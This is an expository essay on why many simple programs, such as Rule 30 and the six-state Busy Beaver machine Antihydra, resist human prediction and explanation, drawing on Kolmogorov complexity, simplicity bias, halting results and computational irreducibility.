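# Program Space and Human Concepts: Why Most Computation Is Hard to Comprehend, and What Can Bridge the Gap

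## Programs, behaviours and what it means to comprehend them

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out without further judgement. Its behaviour is what happens when a machine runs it, meaning either the output or the whole history of states along the way. Program space is the set of all programs that one can write in a given programming system. The set is infinite, and people have written or studied only a tiny part of it. A computer can run any program in the set, given enough time and memory, but people cannot always understand what the program does. Some programs that fit on a single line behave in ways that nobody has yet explained. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, did most to frame this gap between running programs and understanding them as a problem in its own right. Computability theory, cognitive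 science and philosophy each deal with parts of it.

### Universal machines and lists of programs

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other computing machine if its input includes a description of that machine. The universal machine's mechanism stays the same from job to job, and only the input changes. The description in the input is what people now call a program. A laptop is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory. Wolfram concludes in *Some Modern Perspectives on the Quest for Ultimate Knowledge* that computational capability has an upper limit, because a system that can already emulate every other system can be made faster but can't be made to compute anything new.

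One can also list all programs. A program is a text in a fixed alphabet, so only finitely many programs have any given length. The list can therefore start with the programs of one symbol in alphabetical order, continue with those of two symbols, and so on, eventually reaching every program. One can then search the list by running the programs one after another and keeping those that do something useful or curious. In *Mining the Computational Universe*, on the website Edge, Wolfram calls this search "mining" and contrasts it with how engineers normally work, starting from a goal and building the program in steps whose results they can foresee. The number of programs multiplies with every added symbol, so no search gets far down the full list, and people who search keep to small programs of one simple form.

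### Elementary cellular automata and Rule 30

The elementary cellular automaton is such a form. It is an endless row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells of two colours can form eight patterns, so a rule is a table with eight entries, one new colour for each pattern. With two choices per entry, there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, few enough for a person to look at all of them in an afternoon. Small changes to the form greatly increase the number of rules. Using two neighbours on each side gives a table of 32 entries and about 4.3 billion rules. Keeping only the nearest neighbours but using three colours gives 27 entries and about 7.6 trillion rules.

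Each rule has a number. Write black as 1 and white as 0, put the eight patterns in the order below, and read the new colours as a binary number. For Rule 30 the table is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The binary number 00011110 is 30. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) writes the same table as a formula: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

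Start from a single black cell. In the next row, the cell to the left of the centre has the pattern 001, and 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The centre cell has 010, and 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. The cell to the right has 100, and 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. Row 1 is therefore three black cells. In row 2 the centre turns white, since its pattern is now 111 and 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. The cell to its right has 110 and turns white as well, while the new cells at both ends are black. Five steps of this give the following picture, with dots for white cells:

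```
row 0   . . . . . 1 . . . . .
row 1   . . . . 1 1 1 . . . .
row 2   . . . 1 1 . . 1 . . .
row 3   . . 1 1 . 1 1 1 1 . .
row 4   . 1 1 . . 1 . . . 1 .
row 5   1 1 . 1 1 1 1 . 1 1 1
```

The centre column, read downwards, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The pattern does not settle into something simple in any run that Wolfram reports, although he had expected it to. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he describes diagonal bands on the left side and scattered white triangles, but he found no repetition in the first million cells of the centre column, and none of his statistical tests showed a meaningful deviation from perfect randomness.

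A table of eight entries can be enough for universality. In *What Is Ruliology?* (2026), Wolfram counts the universality of Rule 110, another of the 256 rules with such a table, among the established results. *A New Kind of Science* also contains a larger cellular automaton that emulates Rule 90 and then Rule 30 when only its starting row is changed. The starting row acts as the program, since blocks of cells in it encode the rule to emulate.

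### Following, predicting and explaining

Here, a concept is a reusable mental category or rule that lets a person treat many cases as one. "Even number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, mentions force and momentum, which became part of ordinary talk about the world only because people had learned to think mathematically.

A person can comprehend a program at three levels. Following it means checking each step. Predicting it means foreseeing the result without running every step. Explaining it means accounting for the result in a few reusable concepts.

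With some rules a person can easily have all three. Under Rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black. From one black cell, the black region grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can tell without drawing it that row 1,000,000 has 2,000,001 black cells. Rule 90, which makes a cell black only when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, is less obvious. It produces an intricate pattern of triangles inside triangles, but the pattern has a simple description. Its black cells mark the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it, so a person can work out any cell directly.

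Rule 30 is easy to follow. Anyone with the table and a pencil can check the picture above or extend it. The work is dull, and it grows with the square of the number of rows. Reaching row 1,000 takes about a million cells, or eleven and a half days without a break at one cell a second.

Some parts of the pattern are predictable. In the rows above, the second cell from the right end alternates forever between black and white, starting with black in row 1. This is because the last cell on the right is always black, so the OR always gives 1, and XOR with 1 flips the cell beside it at every step. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, records another regularity, noticed by E. Rowland in 2004, in which the black runs at the right end of successive rows have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on.

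The pattern gets harder to comprehend further from its edges. Every diagonal line of cells parallel to either edge eventually repeats. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that the lengths of these repeats grow without limit towards the interior, and gives a three-term formula for calculating any cell on the eighth diagonal from the right without running the rule. However, each cell in the centre column lies on a different diagonal, so a formula for one diagonal gives only one cell of the column, and finding that formula may take as much work as running the rule.

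In October 2019 Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether anyone can compute its nth cell with less than about n steps of work. Running the rule directly takes about n² cell updates. The third question, which concerns prediction, is still open, because nobody has found a method that fast or proved that none exists. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives quick formulas for cells, given the right representation of the pattern, but it doesn't establish a minimum amount of work for a centre cell.

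An explanation would have to account for the column's apparent randomness, but even basic facts about the column remain unproved. Wolfram counts 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white cells in the first billion, but no one has proved that the ratio tends to 1. The column does not become periodic in those billion steps. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, which leaves open whether one can. Condrey proves that, from any finite set of black cells, no column ever settles permanently into one colour, but the method cannot rule out a column that ends up repeating with period two. A billion steps without repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wolfram found a cellular automaton with four colours whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million more.

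A property of XOR may provide part of an explanation. Rule 30 combines the left neighbour with the rest of its input by XOR, and XORing a fair coin toss with any independent value gives another fair coin toss. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) uses this to show that if the starting row consists of independent fair coin tosses, every later cell is black with probability one half. (The lemma as printed omits the independence condition and is false without it, but the theorem still holds because Rule 30 turns one row of independent fair tosses into another.) As a good explanation should, this covers many cases with a single familiar idea. But the theorem does not extend to a starting row with one black cell on white, which does not consist of coin tosses.

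Someone can also predict a behaviour without being able to explain it, or vice versa. The three-term formula for the eighth diagonal predicts every cell correctly but gives little sense of why the cells fall as they do. The coin-toss argument explains why black and white should balance after a random start, but it doesn't predict any individual cell.

The same is true outside cellular automata. Wolfram compares the column with the binary digits of π, which also come from a definite procedure and also look random. Mathematicians have known since the 1760s that these digits never settle into a repeating pattern, but they still don't know whether 0 and 1 occur equally often.

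### Description length

One possible measure of how comprehensible an object is is its description length, the length of its shortest description in a given language. A row of a million cells that alternate between black and white has a very short description in English: "black, white, 500,000 times over". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. If the language is universal, meaning that any program can be written in it, the description length is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity, after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Switching from one universal language to another adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

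The first million cells of Rule 30's centre column look like the coin tosses, but by this measure they belong with the alternating row. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram gives one line of code that produces as many of the cells as one likes. A reader of that line has a very short description of the column but still cannot say why it looks random or whether it will ever repeat. A short description is enough to reproduce an object, but to explain the object, the description must also use concepts a person can reason with.

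### The problem in Wolfram's form

In an October 2023 talk, *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything*, Wolfram argues that very simple rules already produce great richness, but that most of it "doesn't yet connect with things we humans understand or care about". The possible computations vastly outnumber those for which people have concepts. Wolfram proposes to bridge this gap with a computational language, a formal language that represents things in the world, as well as operations on data, in a form both people and machines can use. His company sells one, the Wolfram Language, so he has a commercial interest in this answer. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he gives science a similar role. The planets moved as they did long before anyone understood their motion. Mathematics then provided a description, which people have absorbed so thoroughly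 that it now feels like an ordinary human account.

One concept can cover infinitely many cases, as "even number" does, so having infinitely many computations and a limited stock of concepts does not by itself create a gap. Wolfram's argument also needs the premise that most behaviour has no such brief summary. He bases this on computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome cannot in general be found with much less work than running it. The word "yet" in his statement suggests that people could acquire the missing concepts. If they lack concepts for most programs only in the way they once lacked the concept of momentum, the gap is a matter of learning, and a good formal language could do much to close it. But no language will help with any behaviour that has no summary in concepts a human could acquire.

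The problem grew out of Wolfram's experiments with cellular automata in the early 1980s. He recalls in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* that he at first overlooked Rule 30 because it did not fit his way of thinking, and changed his mind only when he saw a large picture of the pattern. *A New Kind of Science* extended the work to many other kinds of simple program and argued that complex behaviour is common among them. Wolfram now calls the study of what simple rules do "ruliology".

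In *The Concept of the Ruliad* (2021), Wolfram uses the name "ruliad" for the entangled limit of all possible computations, which is the result of following every possible rule in every possible way, from every starting condition and without end. "Entangled" means that paths merge wherever they reach the same state, as 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 3 × 2 both reach 6. In Wolfram's view, human observers sample only tiny parts of the ruliad. He grants that the mathematics needed to define it properly is still at its very beginning.

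## What a typical program does

Wolfram's claim that most computation does not connect with human concepts is about typical programs, but "typical" can mean several things. One can ask what share of all conceivable behaviours has a short description, or ask the same about the behaviours of programs picked at random or of every program of some small size. The answers differ because a few behaviours can account for most programs.

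### Counting behaviours

Suppose that a behaviour is a string of n zeros and ones, such as the first n cells of a column in a cellular automaton. There are 2ⁿ such strings. To shorten one of them by k bits, one needs a description that is at most n − k bits long. There is one string of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of available descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

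Each description specifies at most one string, so the share of n-bit strings that can be shortened by at least k bits is less than 2^(n−k+1) / 2ⁿ = 1 / 2^(k−1). Fewer than 1 in 512 strings can be shortened by 10 bits or more, and fewer than one in a million by 21 bits or more.

The argument assumes only that each description in the language stands for one string, so it also holds for languages nobody has invented yet. New concepts can change which strings have short descriptions, but they can't raise how many do above this limit.

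The number of possible rules grows with the number of inputs even faster than the number of strings grows with length. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its table has 2ⁿ rows with two choices for each row, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Three inputs give the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, and five give the 4.3 billion rules with two neighbours on each side. Ten inputs give 2^1024 functions, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than 2^101 of them can have a description of 100 bits or less, and by the same counting argument, nearly all of them need a description almost as long as their table.

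So most conceivable behaviours have no short summary in any language, but this makes them "alien" only in a weak sense. A typical string looks like a record of coin tosses, and its shortest program is little more than the string and an instruction to print it. Anyone can understand that program, and the string has no hidden structure for a better mind to find. Short programs produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so we can't use this count to predict what a person who tries out short programs will see.

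### Picking programs at random

In the early 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff studied the probability that a universal machine produces a given output when coin tosses determine each bit of its program. This is called the output's algorithmic probability. The usual definition requires that no complete program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. Each program of l bits then has probability 2^(−l).

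An output with a 20-bit program therefore has a probability of at least one in about a million. A record of a million coin tosses, whose shortest program is about a million bits long, has a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000). Longer programs can produce the same output and add to its probability, but the mathematician Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the total lies between 2^(−K(x)) and a fixed multiple of that number, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output x, the length of its shortest program. A random program is thus far more likely to produce a particular output if that output has a short description.

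This theorem is about universal machines, and nobody can compute K(x) in general. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary procedures that turn an input into an output. Their bound on the probability P(x) of an output x, when the input is random, is

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, usually from a compression algorithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the procedure but not on the output. Someone who knows the procedure can run it on every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and assign shorter code words to more common outputs. An output with probability P(x) gets a code word of about −log₂ P(x) bits. If the procedure is simple, the code word is nearly a full description of the output. An output that has no short description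 must therefore be rare.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on systems from several fields:

| System | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that takes up half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | a sequence of 55 bases | which bases bond to each other | under 0.1% |
| Model of a daily biological rhythm | values of 15 parameters | whether a concentration rises or falls at each of 50 times | 2% |
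| Financial trading model | a series of random shocks | whether a price is above or below its reference level at each of 40 times | 0.6% |
| Rules for drawing plants | up to nine symbols | the branching shape | 3% |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | under 0.1% |

In every system except the random matrix, the probability of an output fell steeply as its complexity rose, roughly as the bound predicts. The random matrix also produced a few outputs far more often than others, but these were no simpler than the rest. Its 1,024 entries are each chosen at random, so the matrix is itself complex, and its details determine which outputs are common. When the matrix was instead built by shifting one simple row, simpler outputs were again more likely.

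The bound limits how common complex outputs can be, but it does not guarantee that simple outputs are common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why some simple outputs are rare. The further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Since most inputs are complex, such outputs can account for only a small share of the total probability. It is also unclear how widespread this simplicity bias is. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, finite state machines and neural networks among the systems that show it, while *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats it as an open question which systems will.

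Two things limit what we can conclude about comprehension from these results. First, a simple output is far more likely than any single complex output, but Dingle and colleagues point out that there may be so many complex outputs that together they are more likely than the simple one. Second, "simple" here means "having a short program", so algorithmic probability favours Rule 30's centre column as much as any other output with a program of that length, although a compression algorithm would rate the column as complex. Dingle and colleagues therefore exclude procedures that produce many outputs like this, and give the digits of π as an example. Their results are evidence against the idea that random programs mostly print noise, but they don't show how many outputs with short programs a person could explain.

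### Deciding whether programs halt

Another test of how comprehensible programs are is whether we can tell if they will ever stop. Turing proved that no single procedure answers this halting problem correctly for every program, and Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. But a problem with no general solution can still be easy in most cases, and *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves this of the halting problem for one common kind of Turing machine.

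A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In the version that Hamkins and Miasnikov studied, the tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves past that end, the computation stops but does not count as having halted.

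In its first steps, a machine with a very large number of states and a randomly filled table almost always enters states it has not used before. The table entry for a new state has had no influence on the run so far, so it is equally likely to send the head left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk. George Pólya showed in 1921 that such a walk, started at the end of a one-way line, eventually steps off it with probability 1. So in nearly all of these programs, the head moves off the end of the tape before any state repeats. To find out what such a program does, one can run it for at most as many steps as it has states. The share of programs for which this works approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

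The result depends on the tape having a left end. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, an equally common definition, because the head cannot fall off. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described the question for such tapes as still open. Hamkins and Miasnikov could prove only a weaker statement that also covers these machines. A table for n states has 2n entries, and each avoids the halt state with probability n/(n+1). As n grows, the chance that all of them avoid it tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%, and those programs never halt because they can never enter the halt state.

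The answer can depend entirely on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if every text counted as a program in a language like C++, almost all programs would contain errors and do nothing. To avoid this, Bienvenu and colleagues consider only "optimal" languages, in which the shortest description of any object is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. In these languages, every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer, or none, on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as the programs get longer. If an algorithm failed on very few programs, one could use it to describe the number of halting programs up to length n in far fewer than n bits, which is impossible. The share of programs that halt also does not approach a limit, so the question "what percentage of programs halt?" has no answer in these languages.

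### Wolfram's survey of the 256 rules

Elementary cellular automata avoid the problem of choosing a language for all programs, because anyone can look at every one of them. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram sorts cellular automata into four classes by what they do from random starting rows:

- Class 1: all cells soon have the same colour.
- Class 2: the pattern settles into separate simple structures that stay fixed or repeat.
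- Class 3: the pattern goes on looking random.
- Class 4: order and randomness mix, with small structures that move about and collide.

Under the usual classification, 26 of the 256 rules are in class 3, including Rule 30, and 14 are in class 4, including Rule 110. Together, these two classes contain about 16% of the rules. Most of the others are in class 2.

The classes describe how the pictures look, so they are only a rough guide to what people can comprehend. Rule 90 is in class 3 because it produces a random-looking pattern when started from a random row, although it draws the triangles described earlier when started from a single black cell. Eight of the class 3 rules, including Rule 90, only combine some of the three cells by XOR and in some cases flip the result, so a person can work out any later cell directly from the starting row. That leaves at most 32 rules, one in eight, that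 might be hard to comprehend.

Wolfram concludes from surveys of this kind that sophisticated computation is "quite ubiquitous" among small programs. His principle of computational equivalence goes further, holding that almost any behaviour that is not obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other. For the elementary rules, "ubiquitous" can mean that complex behaviour turns up without much searching, which the 40 rules support, but not that it occurs in most cases. The share of rules with complex behaviour may be quite different among larger rules, and 256 cases of one form are poor evidence about program space as a whole.

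### Busy Beaver machines

The most complete survey of small programs comes from a contest that the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed in 1962. It covers all Turing machines with n states and two symbols, each started on a tape that is endless in both directions and contains only 0s. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting. A machine that runs for more than S(n) steps will never halt, so a program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. People can still find S(n) for a particular n, but they must determine whether every machine with that many states halts. The values for two, three and four states are 6, 21 and 107.

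In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its whole table is:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B". A year later the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this machine to be the champion. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) contains the proof, produced by bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose members are mostly not academics. The proof assistant Coq, which checks every logical step, has verified it.

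Each of the ten entries in a five-state table has 21 possible values, which gives about 16.7 trillion tables. The proof cuts this to 181,385,789 machines by filling in an entry only when a machine reaches it, and by treating machines as one if they differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right. The machines divide as follows:

| How the proof settles them | Machines | Share |
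|---|---|---|
| They halt early or enter a loop | 175,373,810 | 96.7% |
| The main general method for machines without a loop | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Other general methods, or reuse of an earlier proof | 6,641 | 0.004% |
| They halt after a long run | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Individual proofs that they never halt | 13 | 0.000007% |

A machine in a loop repeats the same situation for ever, either in place or while moving along the tape. For most of the rest, the proof shows that the machine never leaves a larger, easily described set of situations in which it never halts. Most machines therefore behave simply, even after the proof has removed many trivial duplicates. Among the 16.7 trillion original tables, 4 of the 21 possible first entries keep the machine in state A, so 19% of all tables move the head in one direction for ever from the first step.

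The 13 machines with individual proofs are the strangest that five states can produce from a blank tape. One enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another keeps two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each is the sum of the two before it), and it would halt only if the counters got out of sync. The last one to be proved manipulates a list of numbers using a scheme related to Gray code, a way of counting in which only one binary digit changes at a time. Its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Nobody designed these machines, yet mathematicians could describe them with counters, Fibonacci numbers and other concepts they already had. For the millions of machines settled by general methods, however, the proof establishes only that they never halt and doesn't explain what they do.

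There are six-state machines that nobody can prove either halt or run forever. The best known is Antihydra, which the collaboration identified in June 2024. Its behaviour depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

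If odd and even numbers turn up about as often as heads and tails, Antihydra will almost certainly never halt. Blanchard and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the chance below one in 10 to the power 224 million. But nobody can prove that it never halts. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 always leads to 1, and which has remained unproven since the 1930s. People can explain Antihydra quite well, using a rule that a schoolchild can follow, but still cannot determine whether it halts.

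As of 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines, including Antihydra, or 1,303 counting equivalent machines separately. Those 1,303 are about one in 25 million of the roughly 33 billion machines in the six-state survey. Part of the difficulty is running time. The current six-state champion takes more steps than a tower of eleven million tens, each the exponent of the one below it. For seven states, bbchallenge lists 15,743,264 undecided machines, many of which may be easy to decide once someone has worked on them.

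People can design larger machines to encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 25 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove the value of S(748) if they are consistent. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

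### Which version of the claim survives

Most of the smallest programs halt early, repeat themselves or settle into simple patterns. In larger spaces, what a typical program does depends on the machine and the language, and no one has measured the share of programs that people could explain. Knowing whether a program halts does not show that it is comprehensible, since that settles only one question about it. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that "most of program space is alien" if this means that most programs do something rich that people cannot grasp.

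Programs that people can't predict appear at very small sizes. Rule 30 needs only eight table entries, and Antihydra needs twelve. People come across such programs by going through short programs in order, and no general method can separate all of them from the rest. Even if only one program in a million were like this, there would be infinitely many of them. These facts are enough to establish a real gap between running programs and understanding them, but they don't show that the typical program is hard to understand.

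The proportion in program space is also a poor guide to the programs people meet in practice, because these are not random samples. Engineers mostly build systems whose behaviour they can foresee. Wolfram adds that biological evolution works more easily with systems that allow shortcuts, and that people tend to notice such systems because their senses pick out regularities. Neural networks are biased towards simplicity even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes meets Dingle and colleagues' conditions for such a bias, so random parameters already tend to give simple functions. Training then selects among these functions for performance on a task. This may favour programs that people find easy to understand, but it need not, since a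 program can perform well without using any human concept.

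## Why a short program can lack a short explanation

Mathematicians have not yet been able to predict what Rule 30 and Antihydra will do, perhaps only because nobody has had the right idea. They have proved that no single method can answer questions about every program, but this doesn't show that a particular program such as Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. For particular programs, there are many failed attempts to find a shortcut and few proofs that none exists. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is broader, but it remains a conjecture.

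### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The usual proof that no procedure can solve the halting problem goes back to Turing. Suppose a procedure H could report correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports about it. This makes H wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

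Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Take the property "doubles its input", and suppose someone had a procedure that recognised it. Given any program P and input x, write a new program Q that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. If P stops on x, Q doubles its input. If P never stops, Q never gets as far as the doubling. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, which no procedure can do in every case. For another property, Q ends by imitating some program that has it. (If a program that never stops already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

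Explaining a complicated program often means claiming that it computes the same thing as a simpler one. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can check every such claim. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or questions with a time limit, such as whether the program stops within a thousand steps.

Both theorems imply that no list of arguments, applied mechanically, will cover all programs, but neither shows that any particular program is impossible to understand. For a given program and input, either "stops" or "never stops" is right, and a procedure that just prints the right answer is correct for that case. The difficulty is knowing which answer is right, and people can often find out with an argument specific to the program, as bbchallenge did for the hardest five-state machines.

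Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that for every formal system there is a machine that never halts, but the system cannot prove that it never halts. If a system that proves no falsehoods had no such machine, one could decide whether any machine halts by running it while listing the system's proofs, until either the machine halted or a proof appeared that it never would. Mathematicians can add an axiom that settles the case, but there will then be another machine that never halts and that the larger system cannot prove never halts.

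Despite these theorems, anyone can find the colour of Rule 30's centre cell in row 1,000,000 by running the rule that far. This takes about a trillion cell updates, and the theorems don't show whether there is a faster way.

### Computational irreducibility

Physicists have formulas that give the positions of two bodies under gravity at any future time, without calculating the positions in between. For three bodies, nobody has found a general formula of this kind. Wolfram has suspected since the early 1980s that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their outcome with much less work than it takes to run them.

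"Much less work" is hard to define exactly. A program that just prints the right colour is a shortcut for any single cell, so irreducibility can only be about programs that work for every n. The definition must also ignore constant factors, because making each tape symbol stand for several can speed up a Turing machine by any constant factor. The amount of work also depends on the type of machine. Checking whether a text of length n reads the same backwards takes about n² steps on a machine with one tape, but only about n steps with two.

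The time hierarchy theorem implies that two-tape machines can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to argue that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than roughly logarithmic factors across all its inputs, because the faster machine would solve some of these problems in fewer steps than the theorem allows. As with the halting problem, this rules out a single shortcut that works for every program, but a particular program may still have its own.

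To define irreducibility for a particular automaton, Zwirn and Delahaye first considered measuring how complex each row is or how slow it is to compute. They rejected these measures because irreducibility should also apply to a process that only outputs yes or no. A single bit is never complex, and a very short program can print it. Irreducibility is about how the outputs depend on one another, so their final definition concerns how the nth output is computed.

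A simulator is a program that writes out the rows of the automaton one after another. An approximate simulator may write other data, as long as a second, fixed program can quickly turn the ith piece of data into row i. The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for every n is an approximate simulator. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that for such an automaton, no program is faster than the best simulator by more than a constant factor.

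Their condition on "quickly" seems too strict. The second program must take a vanishing fraction of the average time that the best simulator spends on a row. Row i of Rule 30 has 2i + 1 cells, and the simulator's average time per row is roughly proportional to i, so the second program would have to finish before it could change more than a small share of the cells. A program that worked with black and white swapped, then swapped them back at the end, would therefore count as using a different method. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) allows a time proportional to the average, which is enough for such a swap.

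Nobody has proved that any well-known system is irreducible in this sense. *Explaining Emergence* lists Rule 110 as an open case, along with Langton's ant, a rule for an "ant" that moves on a grid and flips the colours of the squares it visits. Zwirn and Delahaye name Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in base 10 as candidates, but by their own theorem the last is reducible. Squaring 2 ten times, for example, gives 2^1024 while skipping most of the powers in between. With fast multiplication, this takes far fewer steps than writing out every power in turn.

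Wolfram notes that when the powers of 3 are written in base 6, one below the other, their digits follow the rule of a cellular automaton. The pattern looks complex, and someone who knew only the automaton's table might well take it for irreducible. But anyone who recognises the rows as powers of 3 can use repeated squaring to compute a distant row without computing every row before it. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem. In practice, at least, the representation people start from can affect whether they find a shortcut.

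### Why Rule 90 has a shortcut

Rule 90 is an example of a program that has a shortcut. Each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbours. XOR is addition in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the cell two places to the left, the original cell counted twice, and the cell two places to the right. The two copies of the original cell cancel, leaving the same rule acting over twice the distance. Repeating the argument gives the same rule over distances of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

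*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies this doubling to Rule 102, in which each new cell is the XOR of the old cell and its right neighbour. Computing one cell after 1,024 steps ordinarily takes 524,800 cell updates, but the shortcut takes only one XOR of two cells from the starting row.

If Rule 90 starts from one black cell, the cell at position x after t steps is black if the number of routes to it from the starting cell is odd. A route is a sequence of t moves, each one place to the left or right. It ends at x if (t + x)/2 of its moves go right, so the number of routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2), the number of ways to choose which moves go right. If t + x is odd, there are no routes and the cell is white.

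To find out whether such a number is odd, one does not need to calculate it. If only odd and even matter, (1 + z)² = 1 + z², because the middle term 2z vanishes. Squaring twice more gives (1 + z)⁸ = 1 + z⁸. For row 10 this means

(1 + z)¹⁰ = (1 + z⁸)(1 + z²) = 1 + z² + z⁸ + z¹⁰.

The coefficient of zᵏ in (1 + z)¹⁰ is C(10, k), which is odd only for k = 0, 2, 8 and 10. In binary, 10 is 1010, and these four values of k are exactly the numbers that have a 1 only where 1010 has one. For example, 2 is 0010, so C(10, 2) = 45 is odd, while 3 is 0011, so C(10, 3) = 120 is even. Row 10 therefore has four black cells, at positions −10, −6, 6 and 10.

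The same method works for any row. In binary, 1,000,000 has twenty digits, seven of them 1s, so row 1,000,000 has 2⁷ = 128 black cells among 2,000,001. To find the colour of any cell in it, a person only has to compare two binary numbers of at most twenty digits. For row n, this work grows with log n, whereas running the rule takes about n² updates. For Rules 60 and 188, Wolfram Science's *Examples of reducible systems* gives a second cellular automaton that does this kind of comparison, starting from the binary digits of the cell's row and position.

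### What is proved about Rule 30

In the same arithmetic, Rule 30 is left + centre + right + centre × right. Without the product it would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts like Rule 90's. With the product, the effects of two black cells no longer simply add up, and the terms do not cancel as neatly. Call five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d and e. Two steps later, the middle cell under Rule 90 is a + e. Under Rule 30 it is

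a + d + e + bd + be + cd + ce + de + bde + cde.

Wolfram reports that the expressions get more complicated with further steps and show no sign of simplifying in a way that would save work.

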